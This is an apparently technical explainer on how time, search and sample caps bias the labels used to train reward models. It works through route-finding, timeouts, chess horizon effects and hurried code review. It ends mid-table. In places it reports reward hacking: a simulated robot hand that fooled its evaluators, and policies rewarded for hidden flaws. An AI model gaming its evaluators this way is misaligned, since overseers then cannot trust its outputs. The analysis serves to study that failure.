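# Bias from effort limits in the cheap labels used to train reward models

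## What bounded-effort labels are and how reward models learn from them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores another model's outputs. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several outputs or to train the other model to produce outputs that score well. The reward model learns to score from labelled examples, and the effort spent on each label is usually limited. For example, a search program may stop at a set depth, a tester may run a dozen cases, or a person may get a few minutes per item.

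Suppose a reviewer has five minutes to judge each program a language model writes, and one program contains a flaw that takes a careful reader about twenty minutes to find. After five minutes the reviewer has seen tidy code and nothing wrong, so they label the program good. Other reviewers with the same limit would very likely do the same, because the error comes from the time limit rather than carelessness. This raises the questions of which way such labels err, whether a reward model trained on them repeats the error on programs no reviewer has seen, and how to correct it without spending twenty minutes on every program.

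A *bounded-effort label* is a score or verdict that a person or program gives under a fixed cap on time, search, samples or tests. This cap is the *effort limit*. The *full-effort label* is what the same question would get from a complete or far more thorough evaluation. It serves as the standard of truth, though it is sometimes unreliable. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) cites an experiment in which people checking machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. Lifting the cap won't help much on tasks where people fail without one.

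### From output to label to reward model to policy

The best-known use of reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which shaped how ChatGPT responds to users. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

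Casper and colleagues put the labelling step into notation that is handy here. The model under training is the *policy*. It produces an output $x_i$, and a human $\mathcal{H}$ returns feedback

$$y_i = f(\mathcal{H}, x_i, \epsilon_i),$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is random noise. Developers then fit a reward model to the pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and adjust the policy to raise its expected score. During that last step the policy gets its signal from the reward model alone. The human's judgement reaches it only through whatever the reward model has picked up, and so does the human's haste.

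This matters because the policy is optimised for high scores, so if the reward model overrates a certain kind of output, the policy drifts towards that kind. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robotic hand trained to grasp an object, whose human evaluators saw only flat renderings of the three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move between the evaluators' viewpoint and the object, because they couldn't tell this apart from reaching for it. Those evaluators lacked information, not time, but the same survey notes that a shortage of time or attention can have the same effect, because evaluators don't get to evidence that is available to them.

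The pipeline can run without a human. In puzzle solving and chess, a search program labels positions, a neural network learns to predict the labels, and a player or a later search follows the network's scores.

### Two training objectives

Labels come either as scores for single outputs or as comparisons between two, and each form has its own training objective.

With scores, training pushes the model's prediction towards the label. For numerical labels the usual measure of failure is squared error,

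$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(y_i - r_\theta(x_i)\bigr)^2,$$

where $r_\theta(x_i)$ is the reward model's score for output $x_i$ and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. For right-or-wrong labels, developers use cross-entropy instead: the model outputs a probability that the answer is correct, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual label. A confident prediction on the wrong side costs a lot. Under both measures the prediction with the lowest expected loss is the average label for that kind of input. The loss contains no term for the full-effort label, which the training process never sees.

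With comparisons, a judge looks at two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The standard objective comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests that gives each item a hidden strength. In Lambert's presentation, the probability that a judge prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for prompt $x$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\bigl(r_\theta(x,y_1) - r_\theta(x,y_2)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

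and training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible. A gap of zero between the scores means a coin toss, and a gap of three means about 95 to 5. Only the gap counts: add the same constant to every score and all the probabilities stay put.

Researchers have had trouble comparing the two objectives fairly because each needs a different data format. To allow a fairer comparison, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) added comparisons to an existing collection of rated answers. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) then trained a pool of models on both versions, and those trained on ratings did better by a large margin. The comparison set also leaves out pairs that annotators could not tell apart, since the two-way form of Bradley-Terry cannot represent ties. Hurried annotators presumably find more pairs indistinguishable than patient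 ones do, so leaving those pairs out would make part of the damage from haste appear as missing data rather than as wrong labels.

### Kinds of capped label

| Labeller | Cap | What full effort would be |
|---|---|---|
| Depth-limited search | Moves of lookahead, positions examined, or time per position | Searching until the cheapest solution, or the result of the game, is certain |
| Rollouts (sampled continuations from a partial solution to a final answer) | Number of continuations per step | Enough continuations to pin down the success rate, and a check of the step's own logic |
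| Test suite | Number of test cases, or running time | Every input the specification allows, or a proof |
| Quick human judgement | Seconds or minutes per item | Hours of reading, running the code and looking things up |
| Quick model judgement | Amount of text the judge may write before its verdict | Long written-out reasoning, with sources and tools |

The caps vary widely in practice. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, gave the chess engine Stockfish 50 milliseconds for each legal move it evaluated. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) describes chess labels from the same engine with one second per position, and fifteen seconds for some of the games.

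Researchers mostly use rollouts to label individual steps of a solution for process reward models. A second model, the *completer*, continues from the step several times, and the label depends on how many continuations end in the right answer. *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards* (2025) uses 16 continuations by default. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, distinguish a hard estimate, which labels the step 1 if any continuation succeeds, from a soft estimate, which records the share that succeed. Three successes in 16 give a hard label of 1 and a soft label of about 0.19, so the same capped effort can yield very different labels. *SCAN* (2025) explains that the label measures whether the completer can reach the right answer from that step, and a weak completer can fail even after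 a good step.

The clearest example for human judgements is an experiment by Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*. Volunteers estimated the probability that a numerical comparison was true, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They had 15 seconds for a first answer, another 60 seconds to revise it, and 180 more for a final one. For claims by politicians, where participants could search the web, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. Commercial labelling seldom has such explicit time limits, but labellers are still under time pressure, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists among the conditions that make preference data less reliable than ground truth. Casper and colleagues add that companies often pay evaluators per example, which rewards them for spending less time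 on each one than the official limit allows.

When a language model acts as a judge, a cap on tokens, the word-pieces that models read and write, limits its effort. *SLMJury* (2026) compares a quick, one-word verdict of at most 10 tokens with a reasoned verdict of up to 8,192. Under the 10-token cap, models that always reason before they answer use up all their tokens on reasoning and never reach a verdict.

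### Cost-to-go and heuristics, with a small puzzle

Labelling errors are easiest to work out exactly when the labeller is a search algorithm, so the basic terms of search are worth explaining. In this grid, a piece moves from S to G one square at a time, up, down or sideways, and # marks a wall.

```
. . .
. # .
S # G
. # .
. . .
```

The shortest route goes up two, across two and down two. The *cost-to-go* from a position is the lowest total cost of reaching the goal from there, so the cost-to-go of S is 6. A *heuristic* is any function that estimates the cost-to-go without solving the puzzle. A common heuristic for grids counts the rows and columns between the piece and the goal, ignoring walls. It gives 2 for S.

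A program can also label S by searching a little and using the heuristic where the search stops. Hadar, Agostinelli and Shperberg (2025), in *Beyond Single-Step Updates*, train neural-network heuristics on labels of this type. The search runs for a fixed number of steps, then adds the cost so far to the estimated remaining cost at each position where it stopped. The label is the smallest of these sums. On the grid, one move of lookahead reaches the squares directly above and below S, each with an estimate of 3, so the label is 1 + 3 = 4. Two moves reach the corners, each with an estimate of 4, so the label is 2 + 4 = 6, which is correct even though the search never reached the goal. Without a heuristic, a program that stopped after four moves could record only that the cost-to-go is more than 4. This is a *censored label*, one that records only that the true value lies beyond the effort limit.

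Here the short search's estimate is too low only because the heuristic ignores walls. Hadar and colleagues draw a small graph in which a one-step label is 6 when the correct value is 3, and another in which the one-step label is too low. The standard search algorithm A* is guaranteed to find a shortest path if its heuristic never overestimates, but a heuristic that a neural network has learned from capped labels may overestimate, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

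### Random noise and systematic bias

Back to the program with the hidden flaw. Say its full-effort score is 4 out of 10. Reviewers with five minutes give it 8 on average, and their individual scores scatter around that with a standard deviation of 1. Reviewers with twenty minutes average 4, but they argue more about how bad the flaw is, so their scores scatter with a standard deviation of 2. If the reviewers work independently, the average of $n$ labels has an expected squared error of

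$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n},$$

where $b$ is the distance between the average label and the truth and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. A single quick label has an expected squared error of 16 + 1 = 17, and a single slow label one of 4. With a hundred labels of each kind the figures are 16.01 and 0.04. So a hundred quick reviews, which together take over eight hours, do worse than one review of twenty minutes.

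The term $\sigma^2/n$ comes from random noise and shrinks as more labels are collected. Collecting more labels does not change $b^2$, which comes from *systematic bias*, error with a consistent direction for a given kind of input. In the notation of Casper and colleagues, noise is the $\epsilon_i$, while an effort limit changes the function $f$. The definition specifies a kind of input because labels can be biased on some kinds and not others. The same reviewers may be perfectly accurate on programs that crash at once, and someone who checked their work only on such programs would find no errors.

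Haste also biases comparisons when it changes one answer's score more than the other's. Suppose a second program, clumsy but sound, earns a 7 from both quick and slow reviewers. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes their choices, with these scores as the strengths, quick reviewers prefer the flawed program 73% of the time (a gap of +1) and slow reviewers about 5% of the time (a gap of −3). Collecting more quick comparisons would only make the estimate of 73% more precise. If haste had added four points to both programs, the gap would have stayed at −3 and the quick comparisons would have matched the slow reviewers' preferences.

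Lambert offers a rule of thumb that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while preference data from AI models has little noise but a lot of bias. This seems sensible as a guide to which data is easier to start with, but it is less safe for capped labels. Casper and colleagues point out that annotators' mistakes can be correlated, and a shared deadline is an obvious way for that to happen. Lambert also lists several human biases that can pass into the final model, including a tendency to give too much weight to the beginning of an answer. People who stop reading early would be expected to show roughly this bias, though he does not attribute it to time limits.

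### Why caps exist

Caps exist because labels cost money and training needs a lot of them. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference costs around a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while one AI judgement costs under a cent. A hundred thousand human comparisons therefore cost between $100,000 and $1 million, before paying for any extra care. If each comparison were a program review, they would take about 8,300 hours at five minutes each, or 33,000 hours at twenty.

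Time limits machine labelling too. Ruoss and colleagues needed 15.3 billion move values, which took roughly 8,864 days of engine time on a single processor at 50 milliseconds each. At one second per move, they would have taken about 485 years. Labels that require research take much longer. Evans and colleagues imagine a video lecture whose errors take five hours of fact-checking to expose, and a million such labels would take five million hours. Quick reactions, such as clicks and likes, take very little effort by comparison.

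Spending more on labels raises the limit on effort but doesn't remove it. Casper and colleagues classify simple mistakes from limited time and attention as a problem that better methods could address, but they consider the trade-off between the cost and quality of feedback fundamental to using human feedback.

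## Theory: which way a label errs when the work stops early

Whether a capped label is too high or too low depends on the labelling rule, meaning what the labeller records when the work stops. Depending on the rule, a search stopped after ten moves can give a cost that is exact, too high or too low. Route-finding is a useful first example because every position has a definite true cost and the errors are small enough to work out by hand.

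### Exhaustive search and first-route search

Suppose a program labels a puzzle with the fewest moves needed to reach the goal. It tries every single move, then every sequence of two moves, and so on up to ten. If the goal is within ten moves, the program finds a shortest route and the label is exact. If the goal is farther away, the program can record only "more than 10", a censored label that is imprecise but true. A capped exhaustive search therefore makes no errors, and bias enters only when someone replaces "more than 10" with a number.

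Exhaustive search takes a lot of computation, though. With three choices at each move there are 59,049 sequences of ten moves, and with ten choices there are ten billion. A faster program follows one line of moves, backs up when it hits a dead end or has used its ten moves, and returns the first route that reaches the goal. That route can't cost less than the cheapest one, so the label is either right or too high.

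The cap also limits the error, which comes from stopping at the first route. The label is at most 10, so a state of true cost $c$ can be overestimated by at most $10 - c$. This bound is 6 for a state of true cost 4, 1 for a state of true cost 9, and 0 for a state of true cost 10. Raising the cap allows larger errors. With a limit of 20 moves, the same program could give the state of cost 4 a label of 20.

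### Grouping errors by true cost and by label

In those figures, errors appear to shrink near the limit, but someone who had only the finished labels and rechecked a sample of them would conclude nearly the opposite.

To see why, suppose there are 1,000 states, 100 for each true cost from 1 to 10, and the first route found is equally likely to have any length from the true cost to 10. The average overestimates are then as follows.

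| Value | Average overestimate when this is the true cost | Average overestimate when this is the label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.4 |

A state of cost 2 can be labeled 10, but not the reverse, so the high labels include overestimates from all the lower-cost states. About 707 of the 1,000 labels are too high, and 445 of those are 8, 9 or 10.

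In many puzzles, distant states are more common than near ones. If the number of states doubles with each extra move and everything else stays the same, 63% of all wrong labels are labels of exactly 10. But a label of 10 is wrong only 28% of the time, and is too high by 0.44 on average, compared with 0.69 for a label of 5. So the claim that errors gather near the limit can be true of the number of errors but false of their rate or average size, and anyone who makes it should specify which they mean.

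The two groupings also have different uses. An auditor choosing which labels to recheck can see only the labels, and should start with the high ones. A reward model takes the state as input and learns the average label for similar states, so its errors should look more like the first column, with the worst overestimates on states that are actually close to the goal.

### What to record when time runs out

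Programs that solve hard combinatorial problems, such as finding the shortest tour through a set of cities, sometimes run for a long time, so researchers stop them at a time limit. A stopped run gives only a lower bound on the true runtime, but researchers typically treat it as if it had succeeded at the limit (Hutter, Xu and colleagues, 2012, *Algorithm Runtime Prediction*).

Say the true cost is 12 and the cap is 10. Recording 10 is an underestimate of 2. Another common choice is to record a penalty, and the usual one is ten times the cap. Tornede, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Machine Learning for Online Algorithm Selection under Censored Feedback*, write the general rule as

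$$l = \begin{cases} m & \text{if } m \le C \\ \mathcal{P}(C) & \text{if } m > C \end{cases}$$

where $m$ is the true runtime, $C$ the cap and $\mathcal{P}(C)$ the penalty. With $\mathcal{P}(C) = 10C$ the label is 100, an overestimate of 88. A third option is to leave the case out. This puts no wrong number in the data, but the cases that remain are the ones that finished.

Four problems with true costs of 4, 8, 12 and 16 have an average cost of 10. If the labeller records the cap for the last two, the average falls to 8. If the labeller drops them, it falls to 6, so dropping them biases the average more than recording a number known to be too low. If the labeller records the penalty instead, the average rises to 53.

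The penalty can also err in either direction. A problem that times out at the cap of 10 is labelled 100, which is too high if its true runtime is between 10 and 100 and too low if it is above 100, which can happen because solver runtimes have long tails. The labels jump at the cap, where a problem with a runtime of 10 gets 10 and one with a runtime of 11 gets 100, so the largest overestimates are just past it. The only substitute value that leaves the average unbiased is the mean true runtime of the problems that timed out, which is 14 in this example, but the labeller can't know that mean because it stopped those runs early.

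Dropping cases can also bias the labels for a single kind of problem. Many solvers make random choices, so the same problem might take 6 units of work on half its runs and 30 on the other half. With a cap of 10, only the shorter runs are kept, and the problem appears to take 6 units on average instead of 18.

Tornede and colleagues explain how recording the cap as the label distorts training with squared error. If a problem needs 12 units of work and the cap is 10, the loss penalises a prediction of 11 and favours a prediction of 10, even though 11 is closer to the truth. The same researchers report that recording the cap has worked astonishingly well in practice for choosing between algorithms. This is plausible because the choice depends only on which estimate is lower, and underestimating both may not change their order. Some statistical methods use the lower bound directly, without substituting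 a number for the unknown value.

### Adding an estimate where the search stops

Many search programs combine the cost they have measured with a heuristic for the rest, as in the grid example. The positions where the search stops form its *frontier*, and the label is

$$\min_{\ell}\,\bigl[C(\ell) + h(\ell)\bigr],$$

where $C(\ell)$ is the cost of reaching frontier position $\ell$ and $h(\ell)$ is the heuristic's estimate from there. If the search has found the cheapest way to each frontier position, all the error comes from $h$.

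If $h$ never overestimates, neither does the label. An optimal route to the goal must cross the frontier, and where it does, the sum is at most the true cost. The label is the minimum of these sums, so it is also at most the true cost. If $h$ never underestimates, every sum is at least the true cost, and so is the minimum. If $h$ is never wrong by more than 2 in either direction, neither is the label.

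A learned heuristic usually errs in both directions, and taking the minimum of its estimates then biases the label downward. Suppose two routes both have a true cost of 5, and each estimate is off by +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other. The four possible pairs of estimates are equally likely: 4 and 4, 4 and 6, 6 and 4, 6 and 6. The minimum is 4 in three of them and 6 in one, so its average is 4.5. Each estimate is unbiased by itself, but choosing the lower one introduces a bias because a route is more likely to be chosen when its error is negative.

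With $n$ such routes, the expected minimum is $4 + 2^{1-n}$, which is already 4.06 for five routes. It can't fall below 4 because no single error exceeds 1. Errors with a bell-shaped distribution have no such floor. With a standard deviation of 1, the expected minimum is about 4.4 for two routes, 3.5 for ten and 2.5 for a hundred. A search that reaches more frontier positions can therefore produce a lower and worse label even though each estimate is as good as before. (If the label is a quality score and the rule takes the highest of several noisy scores, the same bias points upward, to 5.5 for two.)

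This effect is weaker when one route is clearly shorter than the other. If the lengths are 5 and 8, for example, the minimum always comes from the same route and averages 5. The average is also 5 if the two estimates always share the same error. Neighboring positions look alike to a neural network, so their errors are probably correlated and the true bias is probably smaller than these figures. The bias should be largest where many routes are almost equally good, which could be at any distance from the cap.

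Hadar and colleagues discuss a more severe kind of underestimate in trained heuristics, the *depression region*, which is a group of states whose estimates are all far below their true cost. Search programs try states with low estimates first, so they go into these regions and waste effort there. One example is a 35-tile sliding puzzle with most tiles in place and the rest close to where they belong. It looks nearly solved, but tiles can move only into the blank square, so it still needs many moves. A network trained on one-step labels estimated the cost at 3.1. Six networks whose training involved a limited search gave estimates between 14.6 and 16.3.

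The 3.1 seems to have more to do with missing training examples than with the short lookahead that capped each label. Three of the six better networks also used one-step labels, and their estimates covered the same range. They differed from the poor network in their training states, which a search had picked.

### Capped random walks

If choosing the minimum causes the downward bias, a rule that takes an average should avoid it. Chen, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Planning under Noise with Neural Operators*, work out such a rule for robots whose movements are noisy. Their network predicts the desirability $\Psi$ of each position, a number between 0 and 1 defined by

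$$\Psi(x) = e^{-V(x)/\lambda},$$

where $V(x)$ is the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal from position $x$ and $\lambda$ is the noise level. Higher costs mean lower desirability.

To label a position, a program starts a random walk there with a weight of 1 and multiplies the weight by a factor between 0 and 1 at each step. If the walk reaches the goal, where the desirability is 1, its result is the weight. If the walk has not reached the goal after $K$ steps, its result is the weight times the desirability of the place where it stopped. The label is the average result of several walks.

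For this rule the cap causes no bias at all, provided the program uses the true desirability at the stopping point. In symbols,

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\Bigl(\prod_{j<\tau} W_j\Bigr)\Psi(\xi_\tau)\Bigr] = \Psi(x),$$

where $W_j$ is the factor for step $j$, $\tau$ is the number of steps taken and $\xi_\tau$ is the stopping point. The reason is that a single step leaves the expected value of weight times desirability unchanged. A hundred steps leave it unchanged too, and so does stopping after one. The proof assumes that every step satisfies certain geometric conditions, which the practical version of the walk can violate near walls.

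The program doesn't have the true desirability, since that's what the network is supposed to learn, so during training it uses a slowly updated copy of the network instead. The label's bias is then the copy's error at the end point multiplied by the weight. For example, if every factor is 0.9, no walk finishes, and the copy is 0.2 too high wherever the walks stop, a ten-step cap gives a bias of $0.9^{10} \times 0.2$, or about +0.07. A fifty-step cap gives about +0.001. If the copy were too low, the label would be too low.

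Chen and colleagues tested caps of 10, 100, 400 and 800 steps in a small training run and measured how often a planner using the network reached the goal. A planner that searched a few moves ahead succeeded 51.9% of the time with a cap of 10 steps, 66.8% with 100, and 69.7% with either 400 or 800. A simpler planner, which just followed the slope of the predicted values, did best at 100 steps with 40.6% and fell to 37.8% at 800. Success rates are only indirect evidence of label bias, because a planner can fail for other reasons. Still, the large gain from 10 to 100 steps is what one would expect if very short walks rely too heavily on an untrained network.

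Converting unbiased estimates of desirability to costs before averaging them also introduces bias. Suppose the true desirability is 0.4 and two walks give 0.2 and 0.6, which average to the correct value. If the program first converts each result to a cost, with $\lambda = 1$, it gets 1.61 and 0.51, which average 1.06, while the true cost is 0.92. The logarithm turns unbiased noise in desirability into an overestimate of cost. Training on desirability directly, as Chen and colleagues do, avoids this.

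### The horizon effect in games

Chess programs stop searching early and choose between noisy estimates on behalf of both players. The standard method, *minimax*, looks a fixed number of turns ahead and scores the positions it reaches with a *static evaluation*, a formula that does no further lookahead. It then works backwards, taking the highest score wherever the program is to move and the lowest wherever the opponent is. A very simple static evaluation adds up the values of the pieces, with 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn.

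Lai (2015) gives a chess example in *Giraffe*. The last move within the search limit is a queen capturing a pawn, so the count shows a gain of 1. But a second pawn defends the first, and the opponent takes the queen on the next turn, so the true result is a loss of 8. Searching one turn deeper would correct this label, but in some other position the recapture would fall just outside the new limit.

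Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, named this the *horizon effect* and split it into two forms. Berliner (1974), in *Chess as Problem Solving*, illustrates both with chess positions. In the negative form, a program pushes an unavoidable loss past the limit, where it no longer counts. In one of his examples, a program that looks three turns ahead has a bishop that will soon be trapped and captured. If the program first offers a pawn, the opponent uses a turn to take it, and the bishop's capture falls outside the three turns. The label then counts only the lost pawn, even though the bishop will be lost too. On its next move, the program offers something else to delay the capture again. Berliner had watched programs do this five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

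The positive form concerns gains, and it can make the label too high or too low. In one of Berliner's positions, White would like a knight on a strong central square, but a black pawn can drive it away at once. A five-turn search finds a series of exchanges after which the knight lands on that square on the last turn, so the label is too high because it includes an advantage that will be gone a move later. In another position, White has a pawn close to promotion. A three-turn search finds a way to make Black give up a knight for the pawn, but a slower plan would force the pawn through to become a queen without letting Black give up a knight for it. The label is too low because the search stops before it reaches the pawn's full value.

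Chi (2019), in *Exploring the Performance of Deep Residual Networks in Crazyhouse Chess*, says that an engine which can't calculate the end of the game gives an "overly optimistic evaluation" of the final position. Chi makes this remark in the introduction to a paper about building an engine and gives no measurements to support it. Berliner called the errors "unpredictable", and his examples show that over-optimism can't be a general rule.

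Even the bias from choosing among noisy scores has no fixed direction in a two-player game. In a simple example, each player always has two moves, every position is really worth 0, and the static evaluation is off by +1 or −1 at random. A one-turn search takes the better of two scores and averages +0.5. A two-turn search averages −0.13 because the opponent chooses last. Three turns give +0.62 and four give −0.31. The label is biased toward whoever moves last before the cutoff, so the error changes direction with each extra turn and grows with each extra pair of turns.

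Game researchers call it *search pathology* when a deeper search gives worse results. *Minimax Pathology and Real Number Minimax Model* credits Beal with first observing it, in a mathematical analysis with seemingly sensible assumptions. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, describes the problem as infrequent in practice. A 2010 study by Nau and others, summarised in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022), found it most pronounced when players have many moves to choose from, neighbouring positions differ a lot in value, and the evaluation can take only a few distinct values. It does occur in parts of chess and in some variants of the board game Kalah. The two-move game above has a very coarse evaluation and completely unrelated errors, so it surely exaggerates the effect in chess.

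The horizon effect is common enough that chess programs have a standard defence against it, *quiescence search*. When the program reaches its depth limit, it keeps following captures and perhaps other forcing moves until the position is quiet, and only then evaluates. Lai calls this the solution, but adds that reduced forms of the effect may remain if the extra search covers too few types of move. Berliner was less satisfied, because he thought the trouble came from using one set of rules before the limit and a narrower set after it. The program with the doomed bishop did search further captures, but it missed the threat because a quiet pawn move had to trap the bishop first.

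This rule fits the idea of errors near the cap better than the earlier rules do. The worst labels belong to positions where something decisive happens a turn or two after the search stops, but this gives little indication of whether those labels are too high or too low.

### Quality labels: finding flaws and confirming merits

Judgements of quality don't usually come with a true cost to compare against, but a simple model still gives the direction of the error. Assume that a checker finds flaws at a constant rate, so that if a flaw is still hidden, the chance of finding it in the next minute is always the same. If a flaw takes $m$ minutes to find on average, the probability that the checker has missed it after $t$ minutes is

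$$P(\text{missed}) = e^{-t/m}.$$

After 5 minutes, the checker has missed 8% of flaws that take an average of 2 minutes to find, and 78% of those that take an average of 20 minutes. If the rule is to label a program good unless the checker finds a flaw, every error is a false positive, so the label is too high.

If this checker reviews 100 programs, of which 60 are sound, 20 have a two-minute flaw and 20 have a twenty-minute flaw, it will label about 77 of them "good" on average. About 17 of those 77, more than a fifth, are flawed, and nearly 16 of the 17 have the twenty-minute flaw.

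Doubling the limit to 10 minutes catches nearly all the quick flaws but still misses 12 of the 20 slow ones. To miss a slow flaw only 8% of the time, the checker would need 50 minutes. The missed flaws are therefore mostly ones whose average time to find is far above the limit. An extra minute, however, is most likely to catch flaws whose average time equals the limit, which follows from maximising $e^{-t/m}/m$ over $m$. At the five-minute mark, another minute catches roughly 7% of five-minute flaws, but only about 3% of two-minute ones and 4% of twenty-minute ones.

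The constant rate is a strong assumption. People get tired, look in the same places twice, and sometimes lack the knowledge to recognise a flaw. If a checker cannot recognise half the flaws of some kind, the miss rate for that kind never falls below 50%, however long the time limit. In an experiment that Casper and colleagues cite, people missed over half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries even with no time limit. The model also leaves out false alarms. A hurried reader may misunderstand correct but unusual code and mark it down, which would make the label too harsh rather than too lenient.

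The error reverses direction if the judge rejects whatever they can't confirm in time. Fact-checkers who accept a claim only after finding a source follow this rule, as do mathematicians who accept a proof only after following every step. If confirmation also happens at a constant rate, the same formula gives the share of sound work that the judge wrongly rejects. With a five-minute limit, that share is 8% for answers that take 2 minutes to confirm on average and 78% for those that take 20. If the judge never confirms a false claim by mistake, every error makes the label too low. The rule that marks a solution step as good if at least one rollout succeeds also tends to err in this direction, because a handful of rollouts from a good step may all fail.

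Two labelers with the same skill and the same five minutes can produce labels with opposite biases, depending on how they rate work they haven't finished checking. A labeler who approves it by default will overrate flawed work that is slow to check, and training on those labels would reward a policy for producing work with well-hidden flaws. A labeler who rejects it by default will underrate sound work that is slow to check, which would reward the policy for sticking to what is quick to verify.

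A judge could also record a probability instead of a verdict. In the example with 100 programs, 78% of those in which the checker finds no flaw are sound, so a score of 0.78 would be right on average for that group. It would still be too high for each flawed program and too low for each sound one. Setting the score also requires knowing how common the slow flaws are, which takes at least some full-effort labels.

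The table lists the direction of error for each rule. It separates cost from quality because underestimating cost makes a state look better, while underestimating quality makes an output look worse.

| Labelling rule | Direction of error | Where the error gathers |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search, "more than 10" left as it is | None | No errors, but no exact values beyond the cap |
| First route found within the cap | Cost too high | Largest possible errors on states of low true cost; most wrong labels close to the cap |
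| Time-out recorded as the cap | Cost too low | Beyond the cap, growing with the true cost |
| Time-out recorded as ten times the cap | Cost too high, unless the true cost exceeds the penalty | Largest overestimates just past the cap |
| Timed-out cases dropped | Average cost too low | Hard cases, which are missing from the data |
| Minimum over frontier estimates with unbiased, independent noise | Cost too low | States with many nearly equal routes |
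| Capped random walk with a learned continuation | Same as the continuation's own error | Short walks that end where the network is poor |
| Depth-limited minimax | Either | Positions where a decisive event falls just after the cutoff |
| Good unless the checker finds a flaw | Quality too high | Flawed work whose flaws are slow to find |
| Bad unless the judge can confirm it | Quality too low | Sound work that is slow to confirm |

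## Theory: how much of the labels' bias a reward model keeps

A reward model can keep all, some or none of the bias in its labels, and it may err in a different direction from them. Training fits the model to thousands of labels at once, and the model may be unable to reproduce every pattern in them. People who use its scores may also need only their order, which a bias in the labels may not change. Selecting outputs by score can do more damage than we would expect from the labels alone.

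### The average label

Squared error and cross-entropy both favour a model that predicts the average label. For squared error, the reason is that the expected loss for an input $x$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-r)^2 \mid x\bigr] = \mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) + \bigl(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x] - r\bigr)^2.$$

The model's score $r$ appears only in the second part, which is zero when the score equals the average label.

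The average label for input $x$ is $q(x) + b(x)$, where $q(x)$ is the full-effort label and $b(x)$ is the bias for that kind of input. A model with enough data and flexibility learns this sum, so it reproduces any bias that is predictable from the input.

The five-minute reviewers in the earlier example approve any program in which they find no flaw. If "good" counts as 1 and "bad" as 0, their labels average 1 for sound programs, 0.78 for programs with a twenty-minute flaw, and 0.08 for programs with a two-minute flaw. The correct score for a program with a twenty-minute flaw is 0, but on these labels a model that outputs 0.05 for such programs has an expected cross-entropy of 2.35, against 0.53 for a model that outputs 0.78. Training therefore pushes the model away from the correct score, and more five-minute labels would only make its estimate of 0.78 more precise.

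This assumes that the model can distinguish programs with slow flaws from sound ones. Suppose it can't, and a batch contains 60 sound programs and 20 with slow flaws. The model then gives all 80 their joint average of 0.945, whereas with full-effort labels it would give them 0.75. The average overestimate across the 80 programs is about 0.19, the same as for a model that does distinguish them. A model that can't tell the two kinds apart spreads the bias over more programs without reducing it.

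### When the bias does little harm

A bias that is equal for all answers to the same prompt cancels in Bradley-Terry comparisons and when someone picks the best of several answers, even if it differs between prompts. If hurried labelers add two points to every answer about law and none to answers about cooking, the ranking of answers to each question doesn't change. The bias does matter with a fixed pass mark, because a rule that keeps everything above 7 would admit legal answers worth 5.5.

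Rankings also stay correct under any distortion that keeps the outputs in order. The scores of 1, 0.78 and 0.08 put sound programs first, so someone who picks the highest-scoring program from a batch gets a sound one if the batch contains any. A correct ranking is not enough for training a policy, because training maximises the average score. For example, one way of writing programs might produce sound code 70% of the time and code with a two-minute flaw otherwise, while another always produces code with a twenty-minute flaw. Their average scores are about 0.72 and 0.78, so the policy learns to write flawed code every time, even though the reward model ranks each individual program correctly.

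Mistakes unrelated to the output, such as pressing the wrong button, average out over many labels, though not always to zero. If reviewers press the wrong button 10% of the time, sound programs average 0.9 instead of 1, and flawed ones average 0.1 instead of 0. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.8, but sound programs still score higher.

The model might also fail to learn the bias. Training often favours simple functions, and "good unless flawed" is a simpler rule than "good unless flawed in a way that a reader finds within five minutes". But "good if tidy" may be simpler than either, and it might fit hurried labels well. The result depends largely on what the model has learned before training on the labels. Research on *weak-to-strong generalization* has studied this question by training a strong student model on labels from a weaker teacher. The student sometimes ends up more accurate than the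 teacher.

### When a student corrects its teacher

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a simple version of the result for squared error. They call the student's remaining error on the teacher's labels the *misfit*, and show that

$$\text{student's true error} \le \text{teacher's true error} - \text{misfit}.$$

The theorem assumes that the student finds the best available fit to the labels, that the true function is among those the student can learn, and that those functions form a convex set, meaning that a weighted average of any two is also in the set. Charikar and colleagues also prove a looser version, with extra error terms, for a student that can only approximate the true function and sees a limited number of labels.

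A small example shows which errors disappear. Suppose the student can learn only straight-line functions of an output's length.

| Length | True quality | Teacher A's label | Teacher B's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
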